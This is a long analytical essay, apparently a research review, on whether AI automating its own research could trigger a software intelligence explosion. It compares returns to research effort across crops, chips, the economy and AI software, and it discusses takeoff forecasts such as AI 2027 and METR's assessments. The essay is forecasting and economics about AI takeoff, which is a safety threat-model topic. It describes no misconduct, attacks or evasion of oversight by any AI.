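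The workforce estimate cannot simply go into the growth equation. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, research labour would rise ten-thousandfold, and with λ at 1.40 progress would immediately become about 400,000 times faster. Chan and colleagues predict no initial jump. Their 17 months begin at today's pace, and they warn that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. Eth and Davidson guess that the initial jump would shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two. The estimate of 20 million is better evidence that labour would stop being scarce than of how much research would speed up.

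### Chips that design chips

Chips helped improve themselves before AI did, and Cunningham and colleagues write that AI has also had feedback loops for a long time. Chan and colleagues also compare AI with chips, but write that AI may differ in how much of the work of producing the next generation it would do. Each time AI takes over another research task, later software improvements speed up a larger part of the research.

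On this account, AI differs from chips only in degree. The growth equation gives a rough idea of how large the difference has to be for growth to speed up. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in the product adds *s* per cent to research effort. The value of *s* is close to 0 for a new strain of wheat and 1 in the derivation above, where AI does all the research. For values in between, growth speeds up only if *s* times *r* is greater than 1. With an *r* of 1.4, as in the example from Chan and colleagues, *s* has to exceed about 0.7.

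The same calculation for chips supports Chan and colleagues. Forethought reports that *r* has been about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for AI chips, though both figures may be somewhat too high. If these figures are right, chip progress would have accelerated even with flat research spending once *s* passed about 0.2. But chipmakers needed more and more researchers to keep up a steady pace. Faster chips must therefore have added little to the research effort behind the next ones, either because engineers did most of the work or because chip speed was not what held them back.

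A high *s* is not enough. For the economy as a whole, *r* is about 0.3, and with returns that low, progress would slow even if the product did all the research. AI's ability to add to its own workforce therefore removes only one of the reasons to expect AI research to behave like other R&D. Labour could grow along with the technology, which rarely happens elsewhere, but the returns to that labour would also have to be several times higher than the economy's to keep progress from slowing.

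A difference of degree can still change the outcome completely. Yudkowsky's illustration was the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each uranium atom that split released neutrons, some of which split more atoms. Several times, the physicists drew a neutron-absorbing rod further out, and the reaction grew a little and levelled off. When they drew it out another twelve inches, each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction kept growing by itself, doubling every two minutes.

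The chain reaction grew this slowly only because a small fraction of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same multiplication and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky did not offer the comparison as evidence about AI, but it shows why a feedback loop's strength and the time each cycle takes both matter. Even if the feedback loops for chips and AI software were equally strong, the software loop would run much faster because it needs no new factories.

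The record of earlier loops favours the sceptics. In *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson imagined a company that uses its tools mainly to build better tools and keeps the improvements to itself. He observed that such "storms" of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he described growth in every economic era, not just one driven by machines, as depending on whether people exhaust the easy ideas faster than a larger economy lets them explore new ones.

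Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a lasting acceleration in AI progress from a "growth spurt", which might end because AI improves only some parts of its own software. If half of a model's computation goes to one process and half to another, and AI can speed up only the second, overall efficiency can at most double. Other parts may be close to their limit. Code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, for example, can improve only twofold.

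Hanson's count is weaker evidence about research that AI does entirely by itself than about the present, when people still direct most of the work at AI companies. People remained the toolmakers in every earlier storm, so none of them shows what happens when *s* approaches 1. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI's contribution to its own improvement is growing but still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues accept that estimate, but think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

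## What takeoff forecasters predict and how they answer the growth record

Most people who responded to Erdil and Barnett argued that the human researchers behind the growth record are a poor guide to AI systems that do research, and that AI companies will automate their own research early, whatever it adds to GDP. They did not dispute the growth accounts.

### Replies to the essay

One reader thought that human limits explain much of R&D's modest contribution. People can keep only about ten things in mind at once and think hard for only a few hours a day, and it takes 28 years to raise a scientist. Yudkowsky had already argued similarly, but the reader added that the same limits slow the spread of inventions, since few people understand a new one well enough to fit it into existing work. This point partly supports Erdil and Barnett. If a shortage of capable people holds back the use of inventions,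 AI would have to do ordinary skilled work, not just research, to relieve it.

The same reader argued for automating research first, because a company that has its researchers automate one narrow task could instead have them build 100,000 artificial researchers, which could then automate 100,000 tasks. This works only if AI can do a researcher's job long before it can do most other office jobs, and Erdil and Barnett deny that it will. When another reader asked whether they believed in superhuman AI, Barnett replied that he did in the long run, but did not see how that made research the main source of value.

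The Effective Altruism Forum reply gives a reason to expect AI to become useful in research early. In research the best ideas matter most and bad ones do little harm, while a surgeon has to avoid mistakes every time. AI that sometimes has brilliant ideas but often makes errors might therefore be useful in a laboratory long before a hospital could trust it.

That author also points out that Erdil and Barnett discuss a runaway loop only in software, although AI could improve chips as well. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software, designs better chips or helps manufacture more chips. The manufacturing loop needs investment across the whole economy and is close to what Erdil and Barnett expect. The chip design loop doesn't need general automation, but it is slower than the software loop.

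### A company whose researchers slow down

Nobody can observe a company with 200,000 world-class AI researchers, so Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, ask what would happen to a company with far less research labour. They imagine three companies with the same total computation, measured in years of use of Nvidia's H100 chip, but very different amounts of labour.

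| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | Today's leading companies after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computation | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

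NormalCorp resembles an AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over the research and does it at 50 times human speed, fitting 50 years of work into one. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in the single week it has. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect at least a similar gain, and their best guess is that progress would be about 20 times faster. Anyone who thinks a shortage of chips would leave AutomatedCorp little better off than NormalCorp has to explain why a comparable shortage of labour would hold SlowCorp back so much.

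One explanation is that companies have already balanced their staff against their chips, so a large cut to either would hurt more than a large increase would help. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat, while one with a hundred times the usual water gains little. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this balance matters much, because the computation available to AI researchers has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012 and research continued at every ratio of people to chips.

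Greenblatt and Lifland also answer forecasts based only on reference classes. They imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people, have researchers only as good as our median ones, and own as much computing power as we do. The aliens' history of research could lead them to expect little from faster researchers, just as ours leads some economists to. Yet moving up to human speed and talent would take them from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland think one would need experiments that vary the labour, or a detailed account of how AI research works, to be confident that returns to labour fall off just at the human level. However, the aliens would be wrong only if SlowCorp really is far less productive than NormalCorp, which is the intuition the argument started from.

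One critic replied that total computation is the wrong thing to hold fixed, because researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest training runs. On this view, companies made those runs larger as they bought more chips, so the number of such experiments hardly grew, and the ten-millionfold increase is no evidence that labour can make progress without them. Greenblatt and Lifland argued that AutomatedCorp could aim for a training run about a thousandth of the size and do many experiments near that scale. This would give up a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, but might be a good trade if research went fast enough. The critic agreed that this was plausible, but doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models as weak as GPT-2.

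Another critic argued that SlowCorp struggles both because it has less labour and because it has to use methods that AI companies developed for a different ratio of people to chips. AutomatedCorp would gain from reversing the first handicap but not from reversing the second, so SlowCorp's losses exaggerate AutomatedCorp's gains. This seems right, and it lowers the estimate by an unspecified amount.

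### AI 2027's speed multipliers

The twentyfold figure is an estimate of the AI R&D progress multiplier, forecasters' term for how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used such multipliers in *Takeoff Forecast* to build the timetable for the scenario *AI 2027*. They start from a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does the best human coder's work 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies running as the company has researchers. They assume it arrives in March 2027 and nobody increases training compute afterwards. For each milestone, they estimate how long people alone would need to reach the next one and how much AI would shorten that time.

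| Milestone | Time people alone would need to reach the next | Progress multiplier | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence, far better than the best people at every cognitive task | | 2,000 | April 2028 |

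The step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take four years of human work, or about ten months at a multiplier of 5 and two months at 25. The simulation gives about four months, because the multiplier rises during the step and the simulation assumes a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Four forecasters from the firm FutureSearch estimated six or seven months for the same step.

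The multiplier of 5 already includes a severe bottleneck. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI makes coding about 100 times faster, but that researchers still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. For the multiplier of 25, they relied most on surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical scenarios.

The forecasters also assume that ideas get harder to find, with each step taking people about five times as long as the one before. The middle estimates add up to 118 years of human research, which the forecast compresses into little more than one. The forecast differs from the economy's record because research speeds up at least as fast as it gets harder. If the speed multiplier stuck at 25, the last two steps would take about four and a half years, and if it stuck at 5, the whole sequence would take more than 23 years.

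The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the multipliers, for which there is little direct evidence. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they consider unavoidable. Their 80 per cent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

### A simulation built on the growth equation

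In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden used a method closer to the economists'. Their simulation uses the idea-production equation and three uncertain inputs: how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, the returns to research effort *r*, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. They ran it many times, drawing the inputs from ranges they thought plausible. They concluded that an explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace into less than one year, but probably not more than ten years' worth.

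The forecasts depart from the growth record in their value of *r*. Forethought's toy model, which assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much work, illustrates the effect. Suppose that automation cuts the time for the next doubling of software efficiency from six months to one. If *r* were 0.3, as in the economy, the second doubling would take about five months and the third about 25. After a year the software would have doubled a little more than twice, compared with twice at the old pace. If *r* were 1.2, each doubling would take 11 per cent less time than the one before, and infinitely many would fit into about nine months.

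At values above 1, only the limits of software stop the explosion. Davidson estimated those limits by interviewing people about how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's, and had reviewers check the answers. He calls the results especially speculative. When readers objected that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely, he agreed that the uncertainty was larger than the simulation allowed.

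### Longer, then shorter

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has since revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, mainly because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

They then moved their forecasts back towards earlier dates. The next milestone they tracked was an "automated coder", AI good enough that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI systems had improved at long coding tasks faster than expected.

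*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. Going from a gain of 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which again leads to mid-2028. Methods based on revenue and on the length of coding tasks gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project also began to account for the time a company needs to train a model before it benefits from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

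Three months later the forecasts moved earlier. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, had studied Anthropic from the inside. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all of them thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

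In one method, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The filtered result deserves less weight because it comes from the few runs in which a model that had just failed happened to be right. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why the model had been wrong. Their evidence also has gaps, since Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

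METR's estimate bears on one part of the growth argument. Erdil and Barnett had cited the modest gains from partly automated research as a reason to doubt an explosion, and the AI Futures Project had lengthened its own forecasts for a similar reason. A doubling of the pace while people still direct the work would weaken that reason considerably, but it would not show that progress will keep accelerating. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds.

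Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks the revisions go in the right direction, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He is cautious partly because a small change in how fast an exponential accelerates can move a forecast date a long way.

### Forecasters who expected less

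Fifteen months before its study of Anthropic, METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The survey was about "effective compute", a measure that combines extra computation with better algorithms. For example, a developer who doubles the computation used and halves the computation needed for a given performance has quadrupled effective compute.

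The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that physical computing power was unlikely to grow faster and that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to accelerate.

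The deadline makes this a demanding test. If progress kept its old pace until mid-2028, it would count only if it then ran nine times faster for the rest of the year. Someone who expected an explosion in 2029 would have given a low number.

METR also asked forecasters to suppose that AI had outdone human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median probability of a tripling by the deadline then rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. The experts considered a tripling more likely than not only under the stronger supposition that an expert panel agreed AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

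The groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. The survey covered events such as a doubling or halving of global energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every such event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when both groups supposed that progress had tripled or risen tenfold. Superforecasters cited physical and technical barriers and human intervention. One can therefore expect much faster AI research and still share Erdil and Barnett's doubt that research alone would transform the economy quickly.

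The medians are fragile because they come from 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the results only suggestive. They are most useful as a record of what informed people thought before the recent revisions.

### What the past underestimates are worth

The track record of AI forecasts is another possible reference class. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent in September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected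 AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

These misses are a reason to adjust the superforecasters' 8 per cent upwards, but weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, because many have the same cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and that his own forecasts often fell between the two possibilities. A single mistake about the trend would produce errors on mathematics, coding and revenue together. Epoch AI scored a different survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly about right.

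The underestimates also concern how capable AI would become, not whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration. Todd credits the progress to larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computation when a model answers, and better software for agents. People could have achieved all of that by spending more on the same kind of research, so Todd's forecasts would have missed by the same amount whether the returns to research effort were high or low.

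An older forecasting error is more relevant to the question. Cotra and Davidson had each published forecasts of when AI would match people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, they were close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, when the actual rate was about 200 per cent. Software research was therefore much more productive than they had assumed, though part of the difference could come from faster growth in the number of researchers and the computation they used.

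*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as they had predicted. By August the AI Futures Project had raised that estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, though it underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But these grades cover the years before the scenario's takeoff, so its multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000 remain untested.

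Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Erdil and Barnett's argument is about that effect, but AI's contribution to the economy is still too small to show whether more of it will come from research or from ordinary work.

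## Returns to research effort in AI and elsewhere

The returns to research effort, *r*, are about 0.3 across the economy, while forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion use values near or above 1 for AI software. These values come from the same equation but rely on different measures of effort and results, which explains part of the gap.

### How economists measure returns

The economy's figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compares research effort with results in several industries, in individual companies and in the United States as a whole. A 2017 working-paper version explains the method. R&D budgets pay for equipment as well as people, so Bloom and his co-authors divide total spending by the earnings of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. They then divide the technology's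 annual percentage growth by this number to get research productivity, the growth each researcher produces.

For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares TFP growth with investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. Since the 1930s the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold while TFP growth has fallen by a little under half, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

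To estimate *r* from this fall, they assume that twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, which sets λ to 1 in the equation for producing ideas. Research productivity then falls at β times the growth rate of the technology. In the economy it fell by 5.3 per cent a year while TFP grew by a little over 1.5 per cent, which gives a β of 3.4. With λ at 1, *r* is 1/β, or about 0.29. Dividing TFP growth by the growth of research effort, which was 4.3 per cent a year, gives about 0.35. The two estimates differ because TFP growth slowed over the period, but both are far below 1.

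The United States has had to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate, and total factor productivity has risen by only about a fifth in each 13-year period.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, use detailed evidence from American agriculture to reject the conclusion that research productivity is falling. They object that this conclusion depends on defining ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. But they accept that research effort has risen much faster than productivity in agriculture and most other sectors, and *r* depends only on that comparison. Bloom and colleagues say that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

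### Crops, companies and chips

For crop yields between 1969 and 2009, Bloom and colleagues counted the research behind each crop in two ways. For corn, soybeans and wheat, β is between 3.7 and 7.2, so *r* is between 0.14 and 0.27. The choice of count changes *r* for corn from 0.14 to 0.22. For cotton, one count gives an *r* of 0.4, while the other shows research becoming more productive over time.

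Data on individual companies give much higher returns. For companies with three decades of data, *r* is between about 0.6 and 1.1, depending on whether the measure of results is sales, stock market value, employment or sales per worker. These figures probably overstate the returns to research, because a company can raise its sales by taking customers from a rival, which adds nothing to the economy's technology, and because the main sample leaves out decades in which a company shrank.

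Research productivity has fallen faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but this is because chip companies expanded their research so quickly, not because each new idea made the next much harder to find. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and research productivity had fallen by 6.8 per cent a year. Transistor density had grown by about 35 per cent a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2, the lowest positive value in the study, and an *r* of about 5.

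Part of the difference in returns between chips and the economy comes from the units used to measure progress. A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't make its buyers twice as productive, so doubling density is a smaller achievement than doubling TFP. For a feedback loop in research, the natural unit is the amount of research labour the technology can supply. Software efficiency comes close to measuring this, transistor density is further from it, and corn yields have almost nothing to do with it. This is a reason to start from estimates for software, even though the data on the economy are much better.

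### Why chip progress did not run away

Although an *r* of 5 is far above 1, chip progress did not speed up by itself. It stayed near 35 per cent a year for four decades because companies kept adding researchers. Under Bloom and colleagues' equation, transistor density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 if the industry had kept its research staff at the 1971 level. It actually rose about three-millionfold.

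Suppose instead that every doubling of density had doubled the number of chip researchers. Each doubling would then have taken about 57 per cent as long as the one before. If the first had taken two years, all the doublings together would have taken less than five years, and density would have become infinite before 1976.

The extra researchers who improved chips were people, whom companies could afford because so many industries wanted better chips. Progress in chips did not supply its own researchers, as progress in AI might, so the history of chips is evidence only that returns to research can stay high for decades.

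### Estimates for software

Computer chess has the best data of any kind of software. Erdil and colleagues used the record of the chess program Stockfish, which shows over time how much less computation it needed to play as well as its earlier versions. Progress was mostly gradual, with one sudden jump in 2020 when the developers added neural networks. Because the jump could look like a change in the trend in an ordinary regression, Erdil and colleagues fitted models in which progress varies randomly and occasionally jumps. They estimate that *r* for chess is 0.83, well above the economy's value but below the threshold.

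Erdil and colleagues warn that even good data on results may not reveal the effect of effort. A measure of effort should at least explain progress better than assuming that effort makes no difference, but they found that often no measure does.

The main estimates for AI come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), whose results Chan and colleagues use. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of people who had published papers in a field, and results by the fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given standard. Their central estimates of *r* are about 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and their estimate for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) is in the same broad range. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

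In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a different model of AI research and estimates the return from efficiency gains alone at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

| Technology | *r* | Eventual gain from 100 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Corn, soybeans and wheat | 0.14 to 0.27 | 2 to 3.5 times |
| Whole economy (TFP) | 0.29 | 4 times |
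| Computer chess | 0.83 | 45 times |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 330 times |
| Language models | 1.89 | 6,000 times |
| Transistor density | 5 | 10 billion times |

Even the lowest end of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, 0.38, is above the economy's 0.29. But the fields in the table may not be typical of software. Forethought cites a study of how fast algorithms of all kinds, not just those in AI, improved on very large problems over several decades. Close to half of the families of algorithms barely improved. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter in less than a year. A forecaster who used all algorithms as the reference class would expect much less improvement than one who used language models. Economists also have little reason to estimate *r* for a field where nothing has changed, so the published estimates probably lean towards successful fields.

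### A hundredfold rise in effort

The last column of the table shows how many times better each technology would eventually be if research effort were permanently 100 times higher than it would otherwise have been. This equals 100 raised to the power *r*. A hundredfold increase is small compared with the AI workforce that Chan and colleagues think one company could run.

With an *r* of 0.3, the hundredfold rise in research effort eventually makes the technology about four times better than it would have been. Much of the gain comes early. If TFP was growing by 1.5 per cent a year, and a hundred times as many researchers found ideas a hundred times as fast, then after five years TFP would be about 2.6 times what it would otherwise have been, and after 20 years about 3.5 times. Quadrupling an economy's productivity would be an enormous change, so automating research could achieve a lot even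 if *r* is low. Duplicated work would slow the gain but, for the same *r*, would not change its eventual size.

With an *r* of 1.2, the same rise eventually makes the technology about 250 times better.

Now suppose that the technology also supplies the researchers, so that a fourfold improvement in software gives four times as many of them. At an *r* of 0.3, these extra researchers improve the software by a further factor of 1.5, which adds enough researchers to improve it by a factor of 1.13, and so on. The gains get smaller each round, and the total comes to about sevenfold. At an *r* of 1.2, the 250-fold gain leads to another of about 760-fold, and then to one of nearly 3,000-fold. Each gain is larger than the last, so the total grows without limit until the software can't be improved any further.

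At the chess figure of 0.83, just below the threshold of 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before, so progress slows. But the rounds shrink so gradually that the total gain would be more than a billionfold, which may be far more than software can improve. The threshold therefore matters greatly for how fast progress becomes but less for how far software eventually gets, because a technology slightly below it could reach the same limits later.

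### What could bias the software estimates

Most of the possible errors come from the measure of effort. Chan and colleagues point out that counting authors leaves out neighbouring fields that also contribute ideas. For example, language models use residual connections, which computer vision researchers developed to pass information past some of a network's layers. As with chess programs, the true *r* is higher than estimated if the neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the field counted. It is lower if the missing effort grew faster, which could have happened if much of the growth was in companies that publish little of their work.

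An author count also treats every author as equally productive. Erdil and colleagues describe a similar problem in the economy-wide figures, where a newly hired researcher may be less productive than the average one. If the quality of researchers falls as a field expands, effort has grown less than measured, and *r* is higher than estimated for both AI and the economy.

Results are also hard to measure precisely. Forethought cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. For a given growth rate of research effort, *r* is proportional to the pace of progress, so it could vary almost threefold within that interval alone.

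Ho and Whitfill measure training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends on running efficiency. The cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, according to an informal analysis that Forethought cites. If running efficiency had improved that much faster than training efficiency, *r* for the workforce would be more than twice as high as the published figure. But some of the fall in cost came from cheaper chips and smaller profit margins, so the true difference between the two rates must be smaller. Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how similar the returns are under the two measures.

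Most estimates also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and programs that let a model use tools. This omission lowers the estimates. Forethought reports that a single such technique often improves performance on a particular task as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase.

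The size of this bias depends on how many such gains a forecaster adds. At one doubling every eight months, training efficiency doubled about 16 times between 2012 and 2023. A fivefold gain is a little over two more doublings, which would raise *r* by about 14 per cent. A hundredfold gain would raise it by about 40 per cent. Combining several techniques could add more, though a gain on one kind of task does not necessarily apply to others.

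Growth in compute has the opposite effect. Researchers had far more compute each year in the period these estimates cover, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress attributed to software may depend on it, partly because some algorithms show their full benefit only at large scale. An estimate that attributes all of the progress to the increase in authors is therefore too high for a world in which the stock of chips has stopped growing.

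*r* may also change as a field matures. In two areas of cancer research, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity rose considerably from 1975 to the mid-1980s before declining. They suggest that ideas may become easier to find at first and harder later. Deep learning is a young field, so its returns may be higher now than they will be when AI takes over the research.

### Counting people or counting dollars

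Another problem with comparing the economy's *r* with AI's is that the two figures are based on different measures of effort. Bloom and colleagues count all R&D spending, including equipment, while Ho and Whitfill count people. A software intelligence explosion would add researchers without adding chips, so the relevant figure is the return to labour alone. Chan and colleagues note that this must be lower than the return to all inputs together, since adding researchers achieves less without more equipment for them to use.

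Suppose that in one year an AI company doubles its research staff, quadruples its research computation, and doubles the efficiency of its software. If staff and computation contribute equally to research effort, doubling either one alone raises total effort by half a doubling. Staff has doubled once and computation twice, so total effort has doubled one and a half times, while software efficiency has doubled once.

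Counting only staff, as an author count does, gives an *r* of 1. Counting both staff and computation, as the economy's figure does, gives 0.67. But if the company had doubled its staff and bought no more chips, effort would have risen by half a doubling and efficiency by a third of a doubling. For an explosion on fixed hardware, *r* is therefore 0.33, although all three figures describe the same company in the same year.

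Applying the same proportions to Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives a rough idea of the possible correction.

| | Counting people only | Counting people and computation | People alone, with computation fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.26 | 0.63 |

The economy's 0.29 corresponds to the middle column, so software research still has returns three to four times as high as the economy's. In this respect, the economy remains a poor reference class for AI. But both figures in the last column are below 1, so in this example the software would improve quickly for a while and then slow down.

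The conclusion depends on the shares of research effort contributed by computation and by people. If computation contributed only a fifth and people the rest, the figure for language models with computation fixed would be 1.26, above the threshold, while the figure for computer vision would still be below it, at 0.84.

The economy-wide estimate of *r* also needs correcting because it is based on attributing all TFP growth to research. If R&D produced only half of that growth, as Erdil and Barnett estimate, the economy's *r* falls to about 0.15, and it would be lower still for researchers without extra equipment. These corrections widen the gap between *r* for software and *r* for the economy, while the correction for computation makes it less likely that AI research alone would pass the threshold.

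Better estimates would require records that AI companies keep private. Chan and colleagues say that estimating *r* for AI requires data on how the companies divide their R&D spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They propose that governments consider requiring companies to report on their research.

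## Whether experiments, chips and training time limit AI research

AI researchers have to test their ideas, as chemists do, so adding researchers without adding chips achieves less than the published values of *r* suggest. Someone who invents a new training method has to train models with and without it, often at several sizes, before anyone can trust the result. A company that gained a million artificial researchers overnight but no new chips might soon have far more ideas than it could test. Beyond a certain point, it may be impossible to go faster without more compute. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

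Other sciences face the same limit. If AI speeds up the search for hypotheses but not the work in the laboratory, untested hypotheses pile up and the bottleneck moves to testing. Scientists would still benefit from being able to choose the most promising hypotheses, but they could not test more of them than before.

AI researchers mostly wait for chips, not for cell cultures or patients, and a company can buy more chips as its revenue grows. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But a software intelligence explosion happens on fixed hardware, so it depends on how much more research a company could do with the chips it already has.

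### Where the research chips go

AI companies use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of their released models. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. The reports listed training and research separately, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company distinguished them. Epoch AI therefore estimated the cost of the final training runs itself, from the likely number of chips, the length of the runs and the rental price of a chip.

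Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. They calculate a share of 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating training data and for training models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending. Even so, testing ideas is clearly one of the largest costs of AI research.

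Some people conclude that chips are already the scarce input. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an early 2025 essay in Inference Magazine, argues that because a cluster of chips for experiments costs billions of dollars and a researcher costs at most a few million, a company whose chips stood idle for lack of ideas would hire more people. The essay also quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who guessed that work on the company's Gemini models would go perhaps five times faster with ten times as much compute.

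At that rate, 10 per cent more compute speeds up progress by about 7 per cent. If doubling both staff and compute doubled the pace, 10 per cent more staff would add about 3 per cent, and ten times the staff would only double the pace. But these figures rest on one person's guess. The argument about hiring is also weaker than it looks, because it shows only that companies keep their chips busy, which they would do even if better ideas could get much more out of the same chips.

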